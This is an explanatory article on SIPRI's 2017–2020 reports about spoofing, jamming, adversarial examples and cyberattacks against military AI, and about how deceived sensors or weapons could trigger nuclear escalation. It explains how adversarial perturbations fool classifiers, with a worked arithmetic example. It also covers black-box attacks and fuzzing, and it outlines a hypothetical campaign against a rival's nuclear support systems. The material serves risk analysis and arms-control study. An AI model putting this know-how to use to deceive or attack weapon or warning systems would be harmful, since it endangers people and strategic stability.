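# SIPRI on spoofing and adversarial attacks against military AI, and the risk of nuclear escalation

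## What are the SIPRI reports, and what do they mean by spoofing?

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), founded in 1966, is an independent Swedish institute that uses open sources to study conflict, armaments, arms control and disarmament. Between 2017 and 2020 it published a study of autonomy in weapon systems and then a series on artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons. Vincent Boulanin, a political scientist at SIPRI, led both projects. He and his co-authors identify weaknesses in military AI, including that an opponent can deceive it. A false navigation signal can send a drone off course, and a slightly altered image can make software mistake one object for another. They worry that armed forces will rely on such systems before they understand this weakness, and that some of these systems will help to guide, warn or protect nuclear forces.

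These publications discuss deception only in scattered remarks. Neither of the two main ones, the 2017 study and the first nuclear volume of 2019, has a chapter on spoofing, and the 2017 study defines the word in a footnote. Both survey a whole field of technology and treat deception as one of several reasons for caution.

### The 2017 study of autonomy

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) is a SIPRI study for diplomats and members of civil society interested in the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons. The foreign ministries of Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland funded the year-long study. Governments began the talks in 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that regulates weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. After three years of informal meetings, they agreed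 to set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Nineteen states and a coalition of campaigners wanted a pre-emptive ban, but most other governments said they were still trying to understand what autonomy in weapons would mean.

The two authors reviewed the technical and military literature, interviewed experts, and surveyed military research projects in China and the ten largest arms-producing countries. They also built a dataset of military systems that perform some function autonomously. By April 2017 it held 381 systems: 175 weapon systems, 195 unarmed systems and 11 whose status they could not determine. Their sources included company websites, defence publications and YouTube videos. They tried to find at least three independent sources for each system, but often could not, and they colour-coded each entry by reliability. They left out guided munitions such as cruise missiles and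 torpedoes, and did not intend the dataset to be comprehensive.

Another limit is that the dataset covers what each system is for, who uses it and what it can do without a human operator, but not attacks on the systems. Boulanin and Verbruggen therefore base what they write about spoofing and doctored images on other people's research, which they cite, rather than on their own dataset.

The reports define autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with its environment. Every autonomous machine has to sense, decide and act, in that order. Someone who deceives the machine by controlling what it senses can therefore influence its decisions and actions without interfering with either directly.

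### The nuclear series of 2019 and 2020

The CCW covers only conventional weapons, so the diplomats' talks left out nuclear weapons. SIPRI studied AI and nuclear weapons in a second project, which lasted two years and was funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation. The institute hypothesized that AI would affect relations between nuclear-armed states differently in each region, so it held regional workshops in Stockholm in May 2018, Beijing in September 2018 and Colombo in February 2019.

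*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk: Euro-Atlantic Perspectives* (Boulanin, 2019) was the first book of essays and came out of the Stockholm workshop. Boulanin edited it and was one of its fourteen authors, who include a computer scientist, a Swedish defence researcher, several scholars of international security and two officials of the UN disarmament office. Most of the essays began as talks at the workshop, which experts from China, India, Israel and Pakistan also attended. Lora Saalman edited Volume II, on East Asia, and Petr Topychkanov edited Volume III, on South Asia. The series ended in June 2020 with *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, in which Boulanin, Saalman and three colleagues (2020) set out their own findings and recommendations. The report examines the AI plans of eight nuclear-armed states. It leaves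 out Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons.

The 2017 study and the 2020 report were each written jointly, with shared responsibility for the whole text. In the 2019 volume, each contributor is responsible only for their own chapter, and Boulanin states in the acknowledgements that the views are not those of SIPRI or the Carnegie Corporation. Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania is therefore speaking for himself, not for SIPRI, when he warns there that hacking or spoofing could lead to the capture or malfunction of a nuclear-armed drone.

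The volume's executive summary comes closest to a collective statement. Its paragraph on the contributors' shared conclusions includes the warning that an intelligent adversary could defeat AI systems with a cyberattack or "even a simple sensor spoofing trick". The warning is informed opinion from specialists whom SIPRI invited, and nobody tested a weapon at the workshop.

### Four kinds of attack

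Jamming means drowning out a signal so that a system cannot use it. If a drone that steers by GPS, the American satellite navigation system, flies within range of a strong transmitter on the same frequency, its receiver can no longer pick out the satellites. Boulanin and Verbruggen call this a key vulnerability, because military systems that navigate autonomously typically depend on GPS. They add that the latest generation of unmanned systems seems to be getting anti-jamming protection and other means of guidance. In the 2019 volume, Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute in London expects an advanced opponent to jam the radio link between a combat drone and its operator at least some of the time. Bronk concludes that such drones must be able to find and attack targets on their own. However, when a drone works without its operator, nobody is there to notice if its sensors are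 giving it false data.

Spoofing means feeding false information to a system's sensors so that it behaves to the attacker's advantage. Boulanin and Verbruggen give essentially this definition in a footnote, citing a civilian source, a technology law clinic's 2016 submission to American road-safety regulators about self-driving vehicles. For example, an attacker might broadcast counterfeit satellite signals instead of jamming the real ones. A drone's receiver locks on to the counterfeit signals and computes a position some kilometres from the true one, and the drone crosses a border that its operators meant it to avoid. A jammed receiver usually gives some sign that it has lost its signal, whereas a well-spoofed one appears to be working normally. The definition also covers deception without radio signals, such as a heated dummy tank that draws the fire of an infrared-guided weapon.

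A cyberattack works through a system's code. Shahar Avin at Cambridge and S. M. Amadae at Helsinki explain in their chapter of Boulanin's volume that software has many lines of code and developers make mistakes in some of them. A patient adversary can find such a mistake and use it to take control of the system or disrupt it. An intruder who found one in a reconnaissance satellite's software, for instance, might alter the pictures it sends to the ground. One defence Avin and Amadae describe is "air-gapping", which means physically separating a computer from any network. It does little against spoofing, because a spoofer changes what reaches the sensors from outside and doesn't need to enter the computer.

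An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often in ways people can't notice, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. (Machine-learning software derives its own rules from large amounts of data.) Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the effect without using the term. They write that a change too small for the human eye to see can make image-recognition software label a picture of a lion as a library. The error comes from what the model has learned, even though the camera may be working perfectly and the picture may really show a lion. Avin and Amadae, who use the term, wrote in 2019 that researchers had studied the problem for several years without finding a robust solution.

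The last two publications' warnings about images also concerned a different generation of equipment. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the use of machine learning in weapon systems was still experimental in 2017. GPS-guided systems were already in service, so jamming and spoofing threatened equipment that armed forces owned, while adversarial examples mainly threatened equipment they might acquire.

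These attacks can overlap. A pattern on a lorry's roof that makes a drone's software classify the lorry as a bus would be both an adversarial example and spoofing, since it deceives the software through the camera. Boulanin's usage also varies a little. In 2019 he writes of spoofing a machine's "sensors or control systems", which is broader than the 2017 footnote. He also discusses two related tactics. In data poisoning, an opponent corrupts the data that a learning system depends on. Fake audio or video orders deceive the human operator rather than the machine.

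The reports cover these attacks very unevenly. In the 2019 volume, only cyberattack has something like a chapter of its own, by Avin and Amadae. Adversarial examples get short passages in that chapter, in one of Boulanin's chapters and in one by Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Spoofing mostly appears in lists of dangers, often beside cyberattack or jamming. In the 2017 study's discussion of navigation, jamming gets two sentences, while spoofing shares one with cyberattack and has a footnote. These brief warnings come from people who know the field, but they don't analyse in detail how an attacker would proceed.

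### Terms from nuclear strategy

In the nuclear series, the term "nuclear weapon systems" covers warheads and the missiles, submarines and aircraft that deliver them, as well as early-warning systems, surveillance, and nuclear command and control. Command and control means the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders direct and restrain their nuclear forces. The broad definition matters for spoofing because early warning and surveillance consist largely of sensors and the software that interprets their data.

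In 2019, Boulanin defines strategic stability as a state of affairs in which countries are confident that their adversaries cannot undermine their nuclear deterrent by nuclear, conventional, cyber or other means. He takes the core of this definition from "The myth of strategic stability", an article by the nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues keep this definition and add a second, based on incentives, under which a situation is stable if no state has a reason to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up its nuclear force (arms race stability).

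Both definitions involve second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. The usual example is submarines that carry nuclear missiles, which would survive even if an attacker destroyed every base and silo on land. In a crisis, a state that doubts its second-strike capability may feel pressure to fire before it loses the chance, while a confident state can wait. Because Podvig's definition depends on confidence, a mistaken belief that the deterrent is in danger can do as much harm as a real danger.

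Escalation, the growth of a crisis or war into a more violent one, can happen without anyone intending it. Boulanin and colleagues call it accidental when it results from a technical failure or unauthorised use, as when a faulty warning computer reports missiles that do not exist and a commander retaliates. They define inadvertent escalation, in the political scientist Barry Posen's words, as "the unintended consequence of a decision to fight a conventional war". More broadly, the term also covers any deliberate action that one side did not expect the other to see as escalatory. Avin and Amadae describe a case that fits both senses, in which one state attacks a satellite to hamper its enemy's conventional forces, unaware that the enemy's nuclear forces also depend on it.

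Spoofing does not fit neatly under either heading. Suppose one navy feeds false positions to another's unmanned patrol boat, and the boat strays towards a port that shelters nuclear-armed submarines. The intrusion is an accident for the boat's owners, because nobody in command ordered it, but for the other navy any clash that follows is an unforeseen result of its deliberate spoofing.

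## Why did SIPRI judge that autonomous weapons are easy to deceive?

Boulanin and Verbruggen argued that computers in 2017 perceived their surroundings with little grasp of context, so an autonomous system "can easily be tricked and defeated by a malevolent actor" or by an unforeseen situation. They supported this with an account of how autonomy works, a survey of military equipment, and two experiments from computer science. The weapons in service worked differently from the software in the experiments, though, so evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

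### From sensing to action

An autonomous machine collects data with its sensors, such as a camera image or a radar echo, and interprets the data with software. Software for detecting targets mostly works by pattern recognition, searching the data for patterns and comparing them with stored examples. The comparison is mathematical and has little in common with human sight. Boulanin and Verbruggen stress that a computer therefore makes very different mistakes from a person. These mistakes are hard to anticipate because the software may misread a picture that looks clear to its operator.

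The control software then chooses an action based on that interpretation. In the simplest machines, it follows if–then rules. Boulanin and Verbruggen give the example of a landmine that detonates when the weight on it lies between two limits. It reacts the same way to a soldier and a sandbag of equal weight. More advanced systems contain a model of the world and compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. The Meteor, a European air-to-air missile, plans the quickest and most energy-efficient route to its target this way. Such planning makes a machine more flexible but doesn't protect it from deception, because a missile given a false target position will plan its route to that position.

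Finally, motors, wings or weapons carry out the decision. Some of these parts have their own sensors, which send the control software data on how the task is going, but this data can't show that the task itself is based on false information.

People often recognize a trick because something about the scene doesn't fit. Software in 2017 could detect that a person was walking, but not why. Dimitri Scheftelowitsch, who wrote an engineer's introduction to autonomous systems for Boulanin's 2019 volume, gives an example from the German driving test, a picture of a residential road with a ball on it. The ball is a minor detail, but it warns a human driver that a child may run out. Boulanin adds that a face-recognition system can't tell a real person from a picture of one.

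### How weapons in service find targets and their way

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that identifies targets by matching sensor data to stored or learned signatures. It dates from the 1970s, and Boulanin and Verbruggen found that it still worked on the same principle. The software in service typically recognises a tank by its shape and height, a missile by its speed or radio emissions, and a submarine by its sound. It compares the signature with a library of templates and, if several objects match, ranks them by fixed criteria. It can't learn new signatures after deployment.

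Such software accepts anything that matches a template and ignores everything else. The Harpy, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target, can recognise a radar but can't tell whether there are civilians around it. Boulanin and Verbruggen raise this as a legal problem. Software this narrow is also easier to deceive, because an adversary only has to imitate the few features it checks.

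ATR also makes many mistakes even when no one is trying to deceive it. Boulanin and Verbruggen, citing a 2011 review by J. Ratches, report that it worked reliably in good weather and against an uncluttered background, but made significantly more false detections in bad weather or against a cluttered background. An opponent can easily add clutter. Progress was slow partly because developers need data showing each target against many backgrounds and in many kinds of weather. Governments often classify such data, so researchers can't share them.

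Of the 381 systems in the SIPRI dataset, at least 154 used autonomy for some step in targeting. In 50 of these, the software advised a human operator, who decided whether to fire. Another 49 could engage targets without direct human involvement. SIPRI could not establish whether 31 more could fire by themselves. The remaining 24 were surveillance systems, nearly all unarmed. Most of the 49 protect ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles. Crews generally supervise them and switch to the autonomous mode only when an attack would come too fast for a person to respond. The figures show how far armed forces had automated targeting, mainly for defence, but don't measure how often anyone could deceive these systems.

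Navigation was more widely automated than targeting. Of the 336 systems in the dataset that could move, 277 could direct their own motion in some way. Those with autonomous navigation mostly used GPS to follow a list of coordinates that a person had entered. Designers intended all of these except missiles and guided munitions to navigate by themselves only where no adversary would interfere.

The war in Ukraine has borne out SIPRI's warning about navigation. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, both sides have jammed and spoofed satellite navigation to send drones and guided munitions off course. Both have also set out decoy vehicles and launchers. These methods work against ordinary receivers, sensors and human observers, so they do not show that armies have defeated target recognition with adversarial examples. SIPRI's evidence on adversarial examples came from laboratory work.

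### The two image experiments

Both SIPRI publications cite the same two papers on neural networks, which are machine-learning programs with many adjustable numerical settings, or weights. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used an optimisation method to search for imperceptible changes that would make a network mislabel a picture. The network labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich".

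SIPRI seems to have taken its lion example second-hand. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite Szegedy and colleagues for software that labels a lion a library, but their wording closely follows the abstract of another paper, which uses the lion to illustrate Szegedy's result. In 2019 Boulanin again cites Szegedy and colleagues, but this time the software mistakes the lion for "a car or a building". He also calls the study recent, although it was more than five years old. None of this affects the study's finding, but the lion is better read as an illustration than as a measured result.

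Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, did the reverse and produced pictures that look like nothing to a person but that a network confidently labels as a familiar object. In their method, modelled on evolution, a computer generates images, keeps those the network scores highest, alters them at random and repeats the process. Against a network that reads handwritten digits, they needed fewer than 50 rounds to produce meaningless images that the network labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

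A larger network, trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, was harder to fool. After 20,000 rounds, its median confidence in images resembling television static was only 21.59%, and its confidence exceeded 99% in just 45 categories. Images with regular patterns fooled it more effectively, with a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Many of these included part of the real object, such as a baseball's red stitching on a white background. Boulanin and Verbruggen repeat the paper's claim that such images are easy to produce, which is true of digits and patterns but much less so of static. They also call the software state of the art, but this network's first guess was wrong for 42.6% of ordinary photographs.

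Nguyen and colleagues also tried to defend the digit-reading network by retraining it to put the fooling images in a category of their own. They then ran the evolution again, and it produced new images that fooled the retrained network, even after many rounds of retraining.

The reason invisible changes can have such large effects is easiest to see in a linear classifier, a much simpler program that multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers have the same weakness, which many people had thought was specific to deep networks.

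The following illustration is not SIPRI's. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and the program reports a tank whenever the total score is above 0. A picture of a lorry scores −3. An attacker now changes every pixel by 0.01, brightening those with positive weights and darkening those with negative weights, so that each change raises the score. If the weights have an average size of 0.05, the score rises by

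10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5.

The lorry now scores +2, and the program reports a tank. No pixel has changed by more than one hundredth of the brightness range, but all 10,000 changes move the score in the same direction. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.05, they would typically move the score by only about 0.05, a hundredth as much as the coordinated changes. A program that copes well with random camera noise can therefore still be fooled by someone who chooses the changes deliberately.

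Szegedy's altered pictures resemble military camouflage, and Nguyen's resemble decoys. But the researchers changed digital files, whereas an attacker in the field can usually change only the object or its surroundings. The disguise would have to work whatever the light and the camera's distance and angle. The two experiments also had little bearing on the weapons already in service, which still used template matching rather than neural networks.

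The weakness has lasted through more than a decade of research on attacks, defences and explanations. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) deals with the type of network that Nguyen and colleagues fooled and, as its title indicates, treats the problem as typical of that type rather than as a defect of a few early models.

### Why testing can't rule deception out

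Boulanin and Verbruggen conclude that weapons can operate safely without supervision only where programmers can predict what will happen and no adversary is trying to defeat the system. Deployed systems could handle only situations their programmers had foreseen, and an enemy using decoys, spoofing or electronic attack will try to create others. Their example of an acceptable use is an air attack on predetermined targets in the territory of technologically inferior forces. This example is doubtful because a force that can't counterfeit a satellite signal may still be able to build a convincing decoy.

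Complex systems are hard to check for such weaknesses. Engineers can use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system meets its specification in every case, or test it in a sample of situations. Proofs become slower and need more computing power as the system grows more complex. Engineers can't test every case because of state–space explosion, in which the possible inputs and internal states become too numerous to try. Even a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the digits in Nguyen's experiment, has about 10^1888 possible versions if each pixel can take 256 shades.

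A well-chosen sample can still show how often a system fails in ordinary use, but it is much less informative about an opponent who searches for rare failures and causes them on purpose. In the lorry example, a tester who added random noise to the picture would almost certainly never see the error that the attacker produced.

Systems that keep learning after deployment are even harder to test, because engineers have to re-evaluate them whenever they learn something new. Boulanin and Verbruggen found no reliable method for doing this. They quote a 2010 report by the office of the US Air Force's chief scientist, according to which the lack of suitable methods prevented "all but relatively low levels of autonomy" from being certified. The lack of certification may not keep the riskiest systems out of service, since the US Air Force had already deployed the Predator drone after it failed its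 operational tests, because it was urgently needed.

Martin Hagström, a Swedish defence researcher and one of Boulanin's contributors, describes a dilemma that better testing would not remove. The law of war requires commanders to limit the harm their weapons do, so they must be able to foresee how a weapon will behave. But an opponent who can also foresee it may be able to deceive the weapon. Hagström describes the Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots down fast incoming threats. Before switching it on, its crew must make sure there is nothing nearby that it could mistake for a target. To do this, they need to know what the gun will react to, which a deceiver would also want to know. Scheftelowitsch likewise sees at least a partial conflict between predictability and the need to defeat an adversary, and thinks policymakers have to resolve it before engineers build the system.

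Making a weapon behave partly at random might make it harder to deceive. Boulanin and Verbruggen explain that randomised algorithms can respond differently to the same input, which would make the weapon harder for an enemy to predict. Its own commander would also find it harder to predict, which is why engineers rarely use such algorithms where a failure could kill people.

Secrecy looks more promising, since a commander can know things about a weapon that the enemy doesn't. It may protect a library of templates fairly well, but it is less dependable for neural networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that an altered image that fools one network often fools others with different designs or training data. An attacker could therefore develop a deception on a substitute network, though secrecy would make its success less certain. Nguyen and colleagues made images that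 two different networks both mislabelled with at least 99.99% confidence, although other images fooled only the network used to make them.

### Machine learning as a defence

Although Boulanin sees machine learning as a source of weakness, he writes in his 2019 chapter on the future of nuclear weapon systems that it could also help delivery systems such as missiles navigate more precisely and better resist jamming and spoofing. He doesn't explain how, but one plausible method is for a drone to compare images from its camera with a stored map. If the satellite signal puts the drone ten kilometres from the position it worked out from the images, the software can reject the signal.

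Machine learning could also speed up the response to unfamiliar jamming. In 2016 the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched a public challenge to build systems that identify and analyse new enemy signals while operating. Analysts had previously done this work afterwards.

Machine learning may also improve target recognition. Boulanin expects neural networks to learn distinctions that are hard to program by hand, such as how a commercial aeroplane differs from a strategic bomber. Engineers could make up for missing data by training the networks on realistic artificial images. He thinks such a system would perform much better than a traditional one, and it might well cope with the clutter and bad weather that defeat stored templates. But it would also be vulnerable to adversarial examples. Page Stoutland, who wrote the volume's chapter on American nuclear forces,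 warns that attackers have spoofed machine-learning systems even without access to their software.

The map-reading drone has the same problem, since it avoids being misled by a false satellite signal only by relying on a camera and a program that someone may also try to fool. Several independent sensors would still help, because an attacker would have to deceive them all at once and consistently. Boulanin still lists spoofing among the reasons autonomous systems would be risky in nuclear roles, and he expects opponents to respond to advances in surveillance by spoofing sensors, jamming communications or corrupting the systems' training data.

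## How could a deceived system lead to accidents or nuclear escalation?

A deceived sensor could lead to nuclear war only if someone believes the false data or a machine acts on it before anyone can object. A nuclear-armed state must then interpret the result as an attack. Boulanin's 2019 volume describes several ways this could happen. Most contributors write about systems that fail on their own or act too quickly, and only a few consider an opponent who deliberately causes the failure.

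### A false picture of an attack

In SIPRI's *Cold war lessons for automation in nuclear weapon systems*, John Borrie of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research compares nuclear command to a dumb-bell. The weights are detection and early warning at one end and the launch of a response at the other, and the bar between them is human assessment and decision. Machines already do much of the work at both ends. Borrie warns that the weights should not touch, because people need room to question the sensor data. His warning concerns malfunctions and excessive trust in machines rather than deception.

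Boulanin expects machine learning to play little part in launching nuclear weapons. He argues that learned algorithms are too unpredictable for nuclear command and control because engineers and operators can't fully understand them. Rule-based software could automate more of the launch process, but nuclear-armed states seem to agree that they shouldn't do this. But in the same chapter, he sees "major promise" in machine learning for early warning and surveillance. A leader might therefore order a launch based on evidence from a machine learning system, even if the launch process itself doesn't use one.

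Jean-Marc Rickli considers a fully automated launch unlikely, but thinks it far more likely that wrong information from an algorithm would cause a crisis to escalate by accident. He writes that the risk grows if adversaries can supply forged data or carry out a "black box attack", which uses a substitute program to work out what will fool the original. Rickli doesn't use the term "spoofing" for this kind of deception. He puts the time available to respond to a nuclear attack at about 30 minutes, and expects faster missiles and AI advisers to shorten it.

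Page Stoutland points out that machine learning could also reduce this risk by helping early-warning radars tell missiles from aeroplanes and birds with fewer false alarms. Such a radar could still be vulnerable to deception.

It's unclear who would want to fake a nuclear attack, since the victim would retaliate against the supposed attacker. An enemy has a better reason to hide a real attack, and Boulanin mentions fake orders that could persuade operators not to respond to one. A third party might also want two other states to fight. Anja Kaspersen and Chris King, the volume's two UN officials, note that third parties might be able to hack or spoof autonomous systems. The most likely motive may be an ordinary military one, such as blinding an enemy's satellites before a conventional battle, with nuclear consequences that the attacker didn't foresee.

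Even a highly automated system can be hard to trick into a launch. The Soviet Union built Perimetr, often called the Dead Hand, to retaliate if an attack destroyed its leadership. According to Petr Topychkanov, sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space must first confirm a nuclear attack. The system then requests a yes or no from the General Staff, from the nuclear briefcase and finally from any command centre of the Strategic Rocket Forces. It starts retaliation only if nobody answers. A spoofer would have to fool the sensors and also cut off everyone who could answer.

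### The computers around nuclear command

Shahar Avin and S. M. Amadae consider the many computers that support nuclear decisions, not only the launch system. They borrow the term "trusted computing base" from computer security, where it means all the mechanisms that enforce a system's security policy. For nuclear deterrence, they presume a policy under which authorised people must always be able to detect a threat that calls for a nuclear response and to launch that response, while unauthorised people must never be able to launch. Spoofing mainly threatens detection, because a false satellite image could show a threat that isn't there or conceal one that is.

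Security engineers try to reduce a computer's "attack surface", all the points at which an attacker can interact with it, by removing functions, limiting what each user may do and restricting inputs. Avin and Amadae explain that autonomy often rules out these precautions, because a machine that has to cope with a complicated world needs many functions and sources of data. Each new camera or data link is another place where false data can enter. Machine learning also makes systems vulnerable to adversarial examples, and developers can't inspect what a system has learned as closely as they can inspect written rules.

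Armed forces have been reluctant to put machine learning into their core launch computers, which they have protected better than their other systems. The authors therefore expect machine learning to appear first in peripheral systems, such as satellites that relay messages and images, simulators for testing strategies, and even the networks that bring news to officials.

In one hypothetical scenario, country A wants to monitor or disrupt country B's nuclear support systems. A first finds out what hardware and software B uses, using machine learning to search procurement and trade records. It then obtains a copy of the software or a remote connection to it and looks for flaws. If A can only send inputs and read outputs, it can use "fuzzing", in which a program tries huge numbers of inputs until one causes a fault. Finally, A attacks through a third party's poorly protected computers and makes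 its traffic resemble B's normal traffic.

This is a cyberattack rather than spoofing, but fuzzing resembles the search for adversarial examples because both look for inputs that make a program misbehave. In a second scenario, A profiles B's politicians, officers and potential recruits, and tests which messages change their behaviour. A might aim to reduce B's nuclear budget, or to make B less likely to answer an ambiguous threat with nuclear weapons.

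According to Avin and Amadae, both operations date back to the cold war, but automation could make them cheaper, faster and harder to trace. No computer is perfectly secure, so defenders rely on making an attack too expensive or risky to attempt. If machine learning lowers the cost enough, a system that was secure in practice becomes vulnerable, even though nobody has changed it.

An attack like this could lead to inadvertent escalation if it hit a satellite that conventional and nuclear forces share. Shared systems also get less security scrutiny because people often don't think of them as nuclear. Avin and Amadae add that doubt is a subtler danger. A cyberattack works best when the victim doesn't notice it, but that secrecy conflicts with deterrence, which works best when each side can see what the other can do. A state that can't tell whether its systems still work may be overconfident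 and make reckless threats, or it may overestimate its weakness and strike first.

Avin and Amadae admit that it is not easy to trace a path from a compromised peripheral system to an unauthorised launch. The evidence for the weaknesses themselves is stronger. They cite reports by the US Government Accountability Office and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, that found American military systems vulnerable to digital attack, including networked components needed to operate nuclear forces. In his conclusion to the volume, Boulanin credits Avin and Amadae with showing that AI makes possible "spoofing involving data poisoning". That overstates how much they wrote about deception, since their chapter is mainly about hacking and influence campaigns.

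### Wrong targets and fast exchanges

An autonomous weapon can act on false data without any human having to believe it. Michael Horowitz warns about spoofing in the most extreme case, a drone carrying a nuclear weapon. He explains that a government that fears an enemy will hack its communications may prefer such an aircraft because it can follow a stored program without a radio link. He expects this mainly of states that feel insecure about their nuclear arsenals. In the 2020 report, Boulanin and colleagues raise the same concern about North Korea, where malfunction, hacking or spoofing could cause a loss of human control and lead to accidental nuclear use.

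Justin Bronk discusses conventional combat drones and mentions spoofing only as a threat to their satellite links. He attributes Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 drone in 2011 to an override of the command link, but an Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had spoofed the drone's GPS, and American officials blamed a malfunction. Bronk also argues that attacking active air-defence radars in a major war doesn't require subtle judgement. This is less reassuring if the enemy can choose where to put a fake radar. For instance, a decoy transmitter beside a nuclear missile base might draw a strike that the base's owners would mistake for an attack on their deterrent.

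Frank Sauer is concerned about speed. Armed forces want to find, select and attack targets before the enemy does, so when one side automates, the other has a reason to do the same. Jürgen Altmann and Sauer had already made this argument in *Autonomous weapon systems and strategic stability* (2017). Sauer cites it when he warns that opposing weapons could set off an escalation in a split second, too fast for people to understand or stop. He writes about brittleness and unpredictable interactions between algorithms, but not about spoofing.

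Nobody has observed such an exchange between armies. Rickli compares it to the "flash crashes" of financial markets and to a 2016 hacking contest between autonomous programs. One program stopped competing halfway through, and another repaired some damage but crippled the machine it was supposed to protect. The contest shows that such programs can behave strangely under attack, though it didn't involve weapons.

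Deception could start a fast exchange of fire, though these authors don't discuss it. Suppose a drone's software mistakes a decoy flare for a missile launch and fires. The other side's defences detect a real shot and fire back. From then on, the data on both sides is accurate, and a person who gets involved a minute later may find no trace of the original trick.

### Fear of losing the second strike

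Horowitz thinks the greatest nuclear danger may come from the use of AI in conventional warfare. A state that expects to lose a conventional war at machine speed, and doubts that its nuclear forces would survive, might let commanders use nuclear weapons without further approval. It might also plan to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack or, in the worst case, strike first. He attributes this instability to the speed of warfare rather than to autonomy, and notes that very fast missiles could have the same effect. His argument doesn't involve spoofing, but a false warning becomes much more dangerous if a state plans to launch on warning.

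Rickli quotes Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, who argue in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries believe it can do as on what it can actually do. An exaggerated announcement could therefore be enough to alarm a government, even if its fear is unjustified. Altmann and Sauer put more weight on what the machines do, such as speeding up attacks until the other side feels it must use its weapons or lose them. The problem in their account is that false sensor data could deceive the machines.

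Nuclear-armed submarines are the usual test case. Some analysts fear that cheap autonomous vessels could find and follow them. Boulanin and colleagues report that naval experts view this possibility with "extreme scepticism", because seawater weakens and distorts the signals that sensors need. Autonomous vessels could still monitor the narrow waters that submarines must cross to reach the open sea, which would worry states with few submarines, such as China, France, India and the United Kingdom.

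A frightened government might respond by building more nuclear weapons, giving up a promise not to use them first, or keeping them on higher alert. It might also rush AI into service and lower its safety standards to keep up, which would make its military more likely to field systems that an enemy can deceive.

Spoofing might also reduce a state's fear that its submarines will be found, because the state could mislead the sensors hunting them. But it can't easily test its spoofing on the enemy's equipment, so it may not feel safe even if the spoofing works.

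### Why a human check may fail

Having a person check the machine may reduce most of these dangers less than it seems. Boulanin and Verbruggen described in 2017 how operators may rely on a system too much or trust it too little. The 2020 report adds the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which an operator who has been watching a machine can't understand the situation quickly enough to take over in an emergency.

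Its examples come from air defence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Boulanin and colleagues, citing a study of the Patriot by John Hawley, attribute the incidents to the out-of-the-loop problem. A later SIPRI paper (2025) cites the same study in a passage on excessive trust. The two explanations are compatible, since people who trust a machine have little reason to keep track of what it is doing.

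In July 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. Boulanin and colleagues treat this as a case of too little trust in the computer, though the crew may have misread the data under stress rather than distrusted it.

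The best-known case of a person catching a false alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite warning system reported five missiles on their way from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false. By Sauer's account, he doubted the alert because the system was new, five missiles made no sense as a first strike, and he had a gut feeling. Accounts differ even within the 2019 volume. Sauer writes that Petrov didn't pass the alert on, while Horowitz writes that he reported a malfunction. Topychkanov adds that the decision to launch wasn't Petrov's and that other sources of warning didn't support the alert. Independent sensors might therefore have prevented a disaster even if Petrov had believed the satellites.

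Enemy deception caused none of these events. The 1983 alarm is usually attributed to sunlight reflected from clouds, which the satellites misidentified as missile exhaust. The cases are evidence of how people handle bad data or a confusing machine, but not of how easily an opponent could supply such data.

An example with invented numbers shows why the independence of a check matters so much. Suppose an opponent fools a warning sensor with probability 0.1, a second source fails to reveal the deception with probability 0.1, and leaders then misread the result as an attack with probability 0.2. The probability of all three is

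0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002,

or 1 in 500. Now suppose the second source relies on the same false data, and so misses the deception with probability 0.8. The probability becomes

0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.016,

or about 1 in 63. The risk is eight times higher, although there are just as many checks as before.

Experts at SIPRI's workshops disagreed about how independent checks would be in practice. A Russian participant said that "Petrov incidents actually happen all the time" and that states with weapons on alert compare several systems before acting. With machine learning, this would probably mean using different algorithms trained on different data. Others replied that an insecure state might lack the money or the will for this. The same altered image can fool different algorithms, so combining sensors that measure different things is safer. The United States uses infrared satellites and ground-based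 radars, so a spoofer would have to fake both the heat of a launch and a matching radar track.

Boulanin and colleagues report the concern that, as warning systems become more complex, people will find it harder to distinguish a malfunction from spoofing or a cyberattack. In a crisis, a commander may mistake a broken sensor for sabotage and conclude that a war has begun.

### SIPRI's later analyses

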